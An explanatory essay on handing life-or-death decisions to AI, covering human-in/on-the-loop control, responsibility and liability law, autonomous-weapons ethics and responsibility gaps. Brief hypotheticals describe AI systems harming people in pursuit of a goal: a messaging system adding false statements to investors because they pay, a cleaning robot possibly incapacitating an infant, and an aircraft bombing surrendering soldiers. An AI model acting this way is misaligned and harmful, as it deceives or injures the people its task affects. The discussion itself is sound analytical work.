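# Delegating high-consequence decisions to AI: human control, responsibility and liability

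## What is delegated, and what it means to answer for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now recommend or make decisions that can kill or injure people. They steer cars, flag tumours on scans, propose military targets and run commands on computer networks. Delegating such a decision means giving software some or all of the work that a person with authority used to do, from forming a judgement to carrying it out. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers disagree about when this is permissible, how much control people must keep, and who answers for it when it goes wrong. Much of the difficulty comes from learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote.

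In a hypothetical case, a hospital emergency department uses a triage model trained on five years of patient records to estimate who can safely go home. One evening a man of 52 comes in with pain between his shoulder blades. The model gives him a low risk score and recommends discharge. The doctor on duty, who has eleven other people waiting, reads the score, examines him briefly and signs the discharge form. He dies that night of a torn aorta.

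### Causing, blame, explaining and paying

His family will want to know what caused his death, whether anyone is to blame, who will explain it to them and who will pay. The everyday word "responsible" covers all of this, and different people can be responsible in different senses. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) used a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish the senses of the word, and gave conditions for each.

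Causing the outcome is the easiest condition to meet. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the outcome. It need not be the main cause. The model's score and the doctor's signature both qualify, and the hospital's decision to staff the evening with one doctor probably does too. An AI system can be a cause in this sense, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise. NHS England has advised people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it is associated with blame. Porter and colleagues reply that this is less of a worry once investigators remember that causing a harm is only one condition of being to blame for it.

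Blame also requires that the person could have chosen otherwise, could have foreseen what might follow, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe each other. The doctor could have refused to sign, but it is harder to say whether she could have foreseen the death. The hospital may have told her that the model outperformed its own staff, and the screen may have shown nothing unusual about this patient. Fault is usually a matter of degree, and she may bear part of it while a manager or an engineer bears the rest.

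Having to explain is a separate burden. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as an employer, a professional regulator or a court. The doctor may owe an explanation even if she did everything properly, because the discharge was her act. (Usage varies: Porter and colleagues keep "moral accountability" for deserving blame.)

Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or be punished for it, can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. If the doctor was careless, the hospital that employs her will normally have to pay, under a rule called vicarious liability. Porter and colleagues list causation among the conditions of liability, but this rule is an exception. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, observes that vicarious responsibility can arise without any causal contribution.

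Responsibility also has a forward-looking sense, the duties that come with a post before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues' tests for a reasonable duty are that it should be clear, suit the setting, be achievable with the support available and not conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to scrutinise every score may well be unachievable with eleven people in the waiting room. Duties can also be lost between organisations, and *What's my role?* classes them as unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. If the supplier and the hospital each expected the other to look out for rare conditions that the model scored too low, nobody held that duty. Better management could fix this, but it might not close the responsibility gap that some philosophers describe, where someone seemingly ought to be responsible for a harm but no one fairly can be.

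### Degrees of delegation

How much the doctor has to answer for depends partly on how much of the decision was left to her. The same triage model could be used at any of four degrees of delegation.

| Degree | In the emergency department | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The model shows a score; the doctor forms her own view and writes the order | The patient stays |
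| Human in the loop | The software prepares the discharge and waits for her approval | The patient stays |
| Human on the loop | The software discharges patients while a nurse watches a screen and can stop it | The patient goes home |
| No human | The software discharges patients and nobody is placed to stop it | The patient goes home |

The right-hand column changes halfway down, and Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the difference there is one of kind. A human in the loop must contribute before the process can produce a decision, whereas a human on the loop can divert a process that runs by default. Older scales of automation rank machines by growing authority and treat this change as one more step, from a computer that acts if the operator approves to one that gives the operator a limited time to veto. The two screens might look almost alike to a busy operator,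 but if the operator does nothing, the first computer does not act and the second does.

On Baum and Laux's account, a compulsory signature is still a gate even when signing becomes routine, so the triage doctor is in the loop whether or not she reads anything before she signs. The term "human in the loop" therefore describes a person's place in the process and doesn't guarantee that the person contributes anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which builds on the same taxonomy, draws the harsher conclusion that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

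One machine can combine several degrees of human control. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A person can still influence the braking beforehand by setting how sensitive it is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "over the loop" for the most distant kind of supervision, in which people set objectives and review performance in aggregate. This lets people supervise large volumes of decisions, but they notice harm to an individual late.

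Writing on weapons uses the same vocabulary. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, defined on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force while an operator can override them. It also counted such a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a difference. The United States' 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons likewise classed human-supervised systems as autonomous, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, noted in *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013). Both positions fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated by a person, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, since a weapon can meet that definition even while an operator watches it.

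The degree of delegation can change after purchase, even if the product's model stays the same. On a quiet morning, the triage doctor reads the notes before she approves each discharge. By February, she is approving forty a shift on the score alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it decays into rubber-stamping as throughput rises. The hospital then changes a setting so that low-risk discharges go through unless someone objects within fifteen minutes, and on some nights nobody is free to object.

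Some equipment has built-in settings for how much is delegated to it. The American Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic mode, which keeps an operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, which CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, described as quite different. According to an engineer at the contractor, the algorithms for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down ballistic missiles.

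Software is moving in the same direction, but faster. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal through many actions, without a person approving each action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that users who face repeated permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that, on several of its plans, the company's programming agent would soon stop asking for approval of each action by default. Instead, an automated check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. Anthropic reported that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in its own testing, so it presents the change as a gain in both safety and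 speed.

Growing confidence in AI systems, like workload, encourages less direct human control. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop as trust in the systems grew. For one participant, who worked on defence surveillance, national law ruled out that move, however capable the technology, because it required human responsibility for lethal decisions.

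### Why a learned system's error is different

When ordinary software fails, an engineer can usually find the faulty instruction. If the triage tool had consisted of rules that doctors wrote, and one rule compared blood pressure with the wrong threshold, someone could find that line, establish who wrote it and correct it. The learned model has no such line, because its code works as the engineers intended, applying a very large set of numbers that training produced. The error lies in the result those numbers give for this patient.

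The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, contrasts learned systems with older rule-based systems, in which the same input gives the same output. A triage model that nobody retrains can also give the same record the same score every time, but its makers can't work out in advance how it will score a patient unlike those in the data. Torn aortas are rare, and if five years of records held only a handful, mostly in patients who had complained of chest pain, the model could do well in every test and still score this man as if he had strained a muscle.

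Testing reduces this risk but does not remove it, because testers can try only the cases they have data for or can imagine. The problem is worse with agents, because their makers design them to be flexible, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions and every failure beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues add that thorough testing of behaviour over many steps costs more than most deployers can afford.

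It may be impossible to find out afterwards why an error happened, sometimes because the system's method is secret. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case the Law Commission cites, a judge sentenced a man relying partly on COMPAS, a tool that estimates the likelihood of reoffending. The man could not examine the tool's method because it was a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge, in part because the score had not been the sole basis of the sentence. If the tool had been a large modern model, full access might not have explained much, since even the designers of such models often cannot trace an output back to reasons. Asking a language model to explain its own answer is not a reliable solution, because the explanation is another output of the same statistical process.

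The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can tell whether the robot misclassified the child as rubbish or calculated that the house would stay cleaner with the child incapacitated. The difference matters for assigning blame, because the first explanation points to the engineers who worked on object recognition and the second to whoever specified the robot's goal.

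Suppliers may also retrain a system after deployment to improve its performance or give it new tasks. A new version of the triage model might be better on average but worse on back pain. The doctor's experience with the old version would then mislead her, and the hospital's original tests would not cover the version in use. An investigator would have to establish which version was running that night.

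The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, tried to capture several of these traits when it defined AI, in a draft statement on liability, as "a technology that is autonomous". *UKJT consultation*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists the three features the phrase is meant to cover: an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the output.

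### The people between training and harm

Many people besides the doctor who signs contribute to the decision. Someone supplied the patient records and prepared them for training. A developer trained the model, possibly building on another company's general-purpose model. An integrator built it into the hospital's software and chose what the doctor would see on the screen. The hospital, as the deploying organisation, bought the product, decided what counted as a low score and drew up the rota. An operator, perhaps a triage nurse, entered the symptoms, and the doctor signed. A regulator had set the terms on which such products could be sold. In an armed force, the commander who authorises an attack has the doctor's role.

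European Union law groups many of these parties into providers, which develop and supply an AI system, and deployers, which use it under their own authority. Baum and Laux recommend these terms for general use. The Law Commission gives a finer breakdown of seven steps, from collecting data to monitoring the system in use. It adds that steps can repeat, one company may carry out several of them, and the companies may be in different countries.

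The party with the most influence over an error can be the one furthest from the patient. The firm that prepared the data never met the patient, yet it may have affected his score more than anyone. The hospital could have stopped using the model that same evening, but it may have had little say in the design. Closeness to the victim and the ability to prevent the harm are both relevant to whether English law imposes a duty of care, and the Law Commission considers it currently unclear what each party in such a chain owes.

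In practice, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure. Porter and colleagues observe that the last human operator is often the easiest person to sue, though often not the most culpable. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) trace part of the problem to how work is first divided between people and machines. When an organisation leaves it unclear who has authority, or reduces the operator's role to clicking a button, the operator loses track of the situation and is less able to catch a failure they will later have to answer for.

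### Grounds of legal responsibility

The law can hold these people and institutions liable on several grounds. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. In common law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused a harm within the scope of that duty. The triage doctor's liability would depend largely on whether a reasonable doctor would have considered more than the score. Strict liability does not require carelessness, so the maker of a defective product, for instance, can owe compensation however careful it was.

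Criminal intent, in the broad sense, is the state of mind, usually intention, knowledge or recklessness, that most crimes require in addition to the forbidden act. It must be a person's state of mind, since a machine cannot stand trial. The Law Commission imagines a company that leaves all its messages to investors to a machine-learning system, which begins to include false statements because they bring in more money. The company is guilty of the relevant offence only if it knew about the false statements or unreasonably took a risk it was aware of. If nobody read the messages, a prosecutor may be unable to prove either.

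Under the international law of state responsibility, a state must answer, usually to other states, for breaches of its obligations that are attributable to it. The conduct of its armed forces counts as its own whether or not any individual soldier has committed a crime.

How much is delegated to an AI system can affect who is liable for harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement took the view that English private law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, according to *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (Society for Computers and Law, July 2026). *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, an account of the statement by the law firm Pinsent Masons, highlights its point that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm from its autonomous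 operation. On that reasoning, the developer of the triage model would be more exposed to liability if the hospital stopped asking for a doctor's signature, though the courts would have to decide.

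## Arguments for and against letting a machine decide

Liability rules determine who bears the cost of a bad decision, but not whether anyone should have let software make it. Philosophers have debated that question mostly for autonomous weapons, where the decision is to kill someone deliberately. Some of their objections are contingent, meaning they depend on facts that could change, such as how often a weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter. Others are principled and would apply even if the machine never made a mistake.

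### The argument from fewer errors

The main argument for delegation runs as follows:

1. For some decisions, a machine would wrongly kill or injure fewer people than the humans who now decide.
2. People ought to prevent wrongful deaths when they can do so without giving up something more important.
3. Letting the machine decide gives up nothing more important.
4. So people ought to let the machine make those decisions.

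The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), gave six reasons to expect that the first premise will come true in war. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. It may have better sensors than people, and it can combine information faster. It has no fear or anger. It need not fit new information to what it already expects, as people under stress often do. That habit may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their offences.

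Arkin compared this prospect with a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that noncombatants were owed dignity and respect. The survey shows that there is much room for improvement, but not that a robot would do better. Arkin himself listed distinguishing combatants from noncombatants as an unsolved problem.

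Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, doubted that the first premise holds in cities and insurgencies. A weapon there must tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, and then work out whether the man with the rifle is a fighter, since in some places men carry guns as a matter of honour. It must also distinguish an unconscious soldier, whom the law protects, from one lying in ambush. Sparrow accepted that the premise might hold for submarine or air combat, where there are few civilians and military machines are easy to recognise. Christof Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer, pointed out that a commander who sends a weapon into an area without civilians has already made the distinction between civilians and fighters for it.

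Sparrow argues that doing better than soldiers may be the wrong standard for a machine. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. People can reasonably be expected never to attack civilians deliberately or negligently, even though armies seldom meet that standard. On Sparrow's view, Arkin's argument works only if the number of civilian dead is all that matters. Heyns would compare machines with people in the same situation, because people break the rules too. His comparison seems fairer for a commander choosing between troops and machines, who can predict some violations from either. Heyns would still scrutinize machines more closely than the average soldier, much as the law expects more skill from a medical specialist than from a general practitioner.

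Some defenders of robotic weapons appeal to the consent of the civilians at risk. Sparrow discusses a claim by Brian Williams that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not freely agreed to either, which leaves only the lower death toll as an argument for the drones.

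Defenders of autonomous weapons often make their support conditional. Arkin later backed a moratorium while researchers establish whether the humanitarian benefits are real, and said he was not averse to a ban if the weapons failed to reduce civilian deaths. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues only that states should not ban them, at least for now. Heyns acknowledges that if the weapons did prove better, commanders might have a duty to use them.

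The same reasoning applies to driving and diagnosis, where the first premise is easier to test because people do both every day and keep records. But even a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) cited reports that Google's cars had driven over 700,000 miles on public roads without an accident, a distance over which human drivers would average about 2.5. If accidents occur independently at that rate, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about an 8% chance of a clean record (e^−2.5 ≈ 0.08). Deaths are much rarer than accidents, so it would take far more miles to show that self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

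### What "errs less" has to mean

An average error rate can hide a dangerous worst case. Suppose 500 people each make one dangerous decision a day and get 3% of them wrong. They make about 15 mistakes a day and, if the mistakes are unrelated, hardly ever more than 30. If 500 copies of a machine that errs 2% of the time replace them, the average falls to 10 mistakes a day. But if all the machine's errors come from one kind of weather, which occurs one day in fifty, all 500 copies will be wrong on that day and none on the other 49.

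Human errors can also cluster, as when a unit panics or obeys a bad order, but copies of one model share every flaw. However, engineers who find the flaw can correct all the copies at once. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns warned that autonomous systems can be brittle, with errors that are unlikely but catastrophic. The military objections listed in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* include failures that cascade at machine speed. A general who fears starting a war by accident might reasonably prefer the 15 mistakes a day to a rare but catastrophic failure.

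The victims may also be different people. Imagine that human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and that self-driving cars would kill 25 occupants and 35 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but 15 more pedestrians would die, and they did not choose to ride in the cars. A stricter test of "errs less" would require the machine to leave no group worse off. Autonomous weapons may fail that test even if they reduce total deaths. Heyns expected them, at least initially, to shift the risks of war onto the other side's fighters and civilians. Human Rights Watch adds that developers' biases, including in their choice of training data, could lead to discriminatory targeting.

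Using machines that make fewer errors per decision can still increase deaths overall if there are more decisions. Heyns argued that states with no troops at risk may go to war more readily, so total casualties could rise even if each war killed fewer people.

Finally, the comparison must include a person who uses the machine for advice. If a doctor who sees the model's risk score does better than either the doctor or the model alone, leaving the decision with the doctor causes no additional deaths.

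### Dignity

Heyns was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions when he wrote the 2013 report, which contains a much-discussed argument against autonomous weapons:

1. Even in war, killing someone is permissible only if a human being deliberates, decides to use lethal force and takes responsibility for the cost of that life.
2. When an autonomous weapon decides whom to kill and when, no human being does this.
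3. So it is wrong to kill with such a weapon, however accurate it is.

Heyns called this an overriding consideration that no number of saved lives could outweigh. He drew on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that international humanitarian law implicitly requires a human decision and that killing without one is inherently arbitrary. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," Heyns told the council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Human Rights Watch objects that the weapons' algorithms reduce people to data points. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that systematic violence can also dehumanise the people who do the killing. In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

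The usual reply to the dignity argument is that older weapons are no more respectful. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away rarely knows whom he will kill, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. Sparrow is sympathetic to the dignity argument but takes this reply seriously. He traces the argument to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even an enemy in war must be treated as a person and not just as part of a situation. If the robot does the killing, this relationship between persons is missing. But if the robot is a tool, the relationship holds between the target and the officer who launched it, as it does with a missile. MacIntosh (2017) similarly compares such weapons to soldiers, whom a commander also sends into battle without directly controlling them. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*,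 acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine should be morally worse than being killed by a human combatant.

One response is to accept the comparison and condemn the older weapons too. Heyns does this for landmines, and says their lack of human deliberation was one of the reasons for banning them. It is harder to condemn long-range missiles, which most armies regard as ordinary.

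Sparrow's own response is that respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. He cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to robots killing people, and takes it as a sign that most people would see the practice as treating human beings like vermin. Sparrow concedes that this makes the case weaker than critics might like, though he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty. But conventions change, and the argument would lose much of its force if people grew used to such weapons.

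### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues object to the way a machine arrives at its decision, even if the decision is correct. They ask the reader to imagine a sociopathic soldier whom moral considerations never move but who attacks only lawful targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war. Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. There is a serious moral reason not to let something decide whom to kill if it cannot act for the right reasons.
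2. To act for a reason, one must take some consideration to count in favour of the act.
3. A machine cannot take anything as a reason, because it has no beliefs or similar attitudes.
4. So there is a serious moral reason not to let a machine decide whom to kill.

One reply is that soldiers also act for bad reasons, including hatred and a taste for violence. Purves and colleagues accept that some sociopaths will always get into an army. But they distinguish this regrettable fact from a policy of deploying sociopaths in large numbers, and they see a decision to use autonomous weapons as such a policy. Another reply is that soldiers' motives do not matter because they act in an official capacity. Purves and colleagues answer that people still care about a police officer's intentions when she is carrying out her duties.

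Mines are a harder case for Purves and colleagues, who object to machines that choose their victims without the right reasons. The objection does not apply to an ordinary mine, which does not choose its victims. On their account, it does apply to a mine with sensors that let it spare children, because that mine chooses without the right reasons. They accept this difference, but add that the improved mine's ability to spare civilians would count strongly in its favour. Many readers will take this as a sign that the objection is weak, or that a commander's reasons for laying the mine are the ones that matter.

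The same paper contains a second objection, that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules, so nobody can program it. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) calls this the anti-codifiability objection. It is most persuasive against software that follows written rules, because a learned system could pick up patterns in human judgements that nobody can state as a rule. Such a system might still give the right answers without understanding why they are right, which raises the argument about reasons again.

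### Mercy and refusal

A soldier can spare someone he is legally entitled to kill, or refuse an order. Heyns feared an army of machines built to meet the minimum standards for soldiers but unable to exceed them. He also said governments might use armed robots against their own people, and repeated the observation that robots do not question their commanders.

Human restraint is far from reliable, which partly answers the argument that soldiers can refuse cruel orders. In Arkin's survey, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Arkin has also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a robot from firing when the law forbids it. This would be a kind of refusal, but its designers would set its limits in advance, and a government that ordered the massacre of a crowd might also control the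 settings. Schieman points out that a person can follow the law and still act immorally, so a machine that obeyed the law perfectly could carry out a cruel but lawful attack that a decent soldier would have refused.

### Which objections better performance would answer

| Objection | Would better performance answer it? |
|---|---|
| The machine mistakes civilians or wounded soldiers for fighters | Yes |
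| Its errors fall mainly on certain groups | Yes, if each group's risk falls |
| Many copies fail together | Only if the worst case improves as well as the average |
| War becomes easier to start | No, and a more accurate weapon might make it worse |
| Nobody can fairly be held responsible for a mistake, as Sparrow has argued | No, though there would be fewer such cases |
| Nobody is left to show mercy or refuse an order | Only in part, through limits set in advance |
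| Killing by machine violates dignity | No |
| The machine cannot act for the right reasons | No, but saving enough lives could outweigh it |

The fear that autonomous weapons will make war easier to start is a contingent objection because it depends on how governments behave, but improving the weapons does not answer it. Purves and colleagues hold that their principled objection to these weapons always applies, but they accept that a large enough reduction in moral or practical mistakes could outweigh it. Heyns does not accept that fewer mistakes could outweigh the loss of dignity, so on his view the error rates discussed above cannot settle whether autonomous weapons are acceptable.

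### Medicine and driving

Heyns's argument about lethal force does not extend easily to hospitals and roads. He observed in his report that surgical and rescue robots already affect who lives and dies, but that none of them decides to kill. Neither a triage model nor a car that brakes too late is meant to kill anyone. The man with the torn aorta died because of a mistake, and his family's main complaint against the model would be that it was inaccurate for patients like him.

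The dignity argument could extend beyond war, because the complaint about reducing people to data points applies to a medical risk score as well as a target list. Heyns also contrasted machines that call the lines in sport with decisions in court, which require value judgements and which legal systems are reluctant to make in the defendant's absence. On this broader version, it is wrong to let something that cannot understand a human life make a grave judgement about it. That would be an objection to software that chose which of two patients got the last ventilator, but a much weaker one to software that reads a scan, where the patient wants a correct answer. A patient may also be able to refuse the software and ask for a doctor, a choice that civilians in a war zone do not have.

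Purves and colleagues hoped their objection to autonomous weapons would not apply to driverless cars, but admitted that any sound objection to such weapons might also apply to peaceful machines. They see the advantage of driverless cars as avoiding drivers' practical mistakes rather than exercising moral judgement. Passengers also choose their destination and may be able to take back control. The hardest case is a crash in which the car must hit one of two people, because its software then determines who is hurt. Even then, unlike a weapon, the car has no purpose that requires anyone's death. A pedestrian might still object that the car's design puts her at greater risk to protect its passengers, but she could make the same complaint about a human driver who swerved towards her to save himself.

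## Whether a learned system's errors leave no one responsible

A pedestrian injured by a careless driver can blame the driver. If learned software was steering, several philosophers think that even a thorough investigation may find nobody who deserves blame, because everyone involved has a good excuse. Their critics think that these excuses are weaker than they look, or that harm for which nobody was to blame also happened before such software existed.

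### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary products. If someone burns his house down while using a candle properly, people blame him, but if the candle explodes, they blame the manufacturer. Matthias attributes the difference to control. A user who knows what a product will do can decide how to use it, so a manual, even an unwritten one, transfers control from the maker to the user. If the product does something outside the manual, the maker remains responsible.

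With a machine that learns, he argues, control no longer passes in this way:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, because its behaviour depends partly on what it meets in use.
3. The operator cannot predict this either, because no manual can list behaviour that the maker does not know about.
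4. So neither of them had the control that responsibility requires, and no one is responsible for the harm.

One of his examples is a Mars rover that stores images of the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses this information to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and correctly coded, and that the rover relied on images it had gathered after landing. Another example is a robot pet that learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a child.

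Matthias adds that some of these machines have to make mistakes to work. The lifts in a ninety-storey tower can adapt to a week-long conference on the 34th floor only by trying new patterns, some of which will be bad, so their designer has to permit such errors. A human expert can't always check the output either, because a machine that diagnoses cancer may be meant for places with no pathologist. Matthias thinks that society will not give up such machines and will therefore have to face the responsibility gap.

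The second step is most convincing for systems that keep learning in use. Many models stay fixed between updates, as the triage model in the emergency department may have done, and the hospital could have tested it on as many old records as it wanted. Matthias would answer that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it, so testers only sample its behaviour. But a sample could still show the hospital that the model misses, say, one torn aorta in five, even if the hospital could not predict which cases it would miss.

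A company that knows one in a thousand of its ladders will snap can't say which customer will fall, but it knows enough to be responsible for the falls. Matthias was therefore too quick to dismiss this kind of knowledge, in a footnote, because a statistic can't guarantee against errors. Much of the later debate is about whether foreseeing a rate of harm is enough for responsibility, or whether someone must be able to foresee the particular case.

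### Sparrow's version for weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has identified the soldiers correctly and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

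The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, those who send it into battle accept the risk. Sparrow also thinks that a system that learns from experience will eventually make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

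The commanding officer is the next person who might be held responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that miss their target, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order. Sparrow allows that this reasoning may be good enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence the choice without determining it, so punishing the officer becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

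The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that people can hold something morally responsible only if they can punish it, and that they can punish it only if it can suffer. An army could dismantle the aircraft, but nobody would think that this punished it for its crime. If engineers did build a machine whose suffering mattered, its destruction in battle would matter too, and the army would lose its reason for sending machines instead of soldiers.

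Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

The argument depends heavily on how much autonomy the weapon has. Sparrow says that existing weapons resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray, and he admits that it remains mysterious in what sense a more autonomous weapon "could" choose otherwise. A trained targeting network can be hard to predict without making choices in a sense that would excuse the officer who launched it. Sparrow compares future weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to answer for what they do. The comparison can also support the opposite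 conclusion, because many people would blame the officer who armed the children for the killings, and would blame him more because the children could not answer for themselves.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke rejects Sparrow's conclusion by considering the whole military chain of command instead of looking for one person who carries all the responsibility. This makes it easier to find people who contributed to the bombing, but it doesn't show that any of them had the state of mind that a criminal conviction requires.

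### Several gaps instead of one

Both arguments are mainly about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that AI can also weaken other forms of responsibility.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for a wrong | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
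| Moral accountability | A person who can explain her reasons to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis, because it rests on software she cannot explain |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | A government department bases its decisions on a private company's system, which citizens cannot easily scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Engineers and managers look only at a product's technical benefits |

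These gaps need different remedies. Software that gave the doctor a reliable explanation would help with moral accountability, but there might still be nobody to blame if she had good reason to trust a wrong diagnosis. Training engineers to think about harm could strengthen active responsibility without making the system easier for the public to understand.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap predates learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies produced it whenever many people each contributed a little to a bad result, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors, like those in the long chain behind the triage model, and its opacity and unpredictability make it harder to show that any one person knew enough to be at fault.

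The philosopher John Danaher described a further problem, the retribution gap. People who suffer a serious wrong often want someone punished, but when a robot causes the harm, there may be nobody who deserves it. Suppose a self-driving car kills a child although its makers took every reasonable care. The company apologises and pays the parents promptly, but they still want someone punished. A retribution gap differs from a culpability gap because it depends on what people want as well as on what anyone deserves. If the parents wanted only an explanation and the money, there would be no retribution gap, even though nobody would be to blame. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, finds that many people's horror at military robots rests on a similar thought, that there would be no one to punish for the harm.

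Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report Danaher's worry that people may look for a scapegoat. Longo (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that blame for a drone swarm's failures tends to fall on its operator unless organisations assign roles explicitly.

### Blaming the decision to deploy

An obvious reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that somebody chose to use a machine whose behaviour they could not predict. A drunk driver cannot control his car at the moment it hits someone, but people blame him for the death because he could have chosen not to drink. A hospital that installs a triage model without testing it on rare conditions is in a similar position. Matthias anticipated this reply and granted that a company might be responsible for selling a learning lift if it did not advertise the dangers properly. But he set this aside as a different matter and added that there might have been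 no safer system to choose.

The reply holds for reckless and careless deployments, but not for careful ones. Suppose a hospital sends home 30,000 emergency patients a year, and its doctors, working alone, miss a fatal condition in nine. The board tests a triage model on years of records, including rare conditions, and finds that with the model the hospital would miss three. It publishes the figures and has staff check the results every week. In the first year three patients die at home, and their families can't point to anyone who was careless. The board foresaw about three deaths, but it is hard to say that it did wrong, since without the model about six more patients would have died.

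Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp would deny that these deaths leave a responsibility gap. On their view, when a machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine's risks exceed a morally acceptable level. Their view seems right about the careful hospital, because the risk that led to its patients' deaths was worth taking.

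The account is less satisfying when several firms each meet a reasonable standard for their own component but the assembled system is too dangerous. The system then has a control gap, but perhaps no individual is at fault for leaving it open. The account also fits Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers badly. Even if such a bombing happened once in a million missions, it would be odd to call it a blameless accident, because the weapon recognised that the soldiers had surrendered and killed them anyway.

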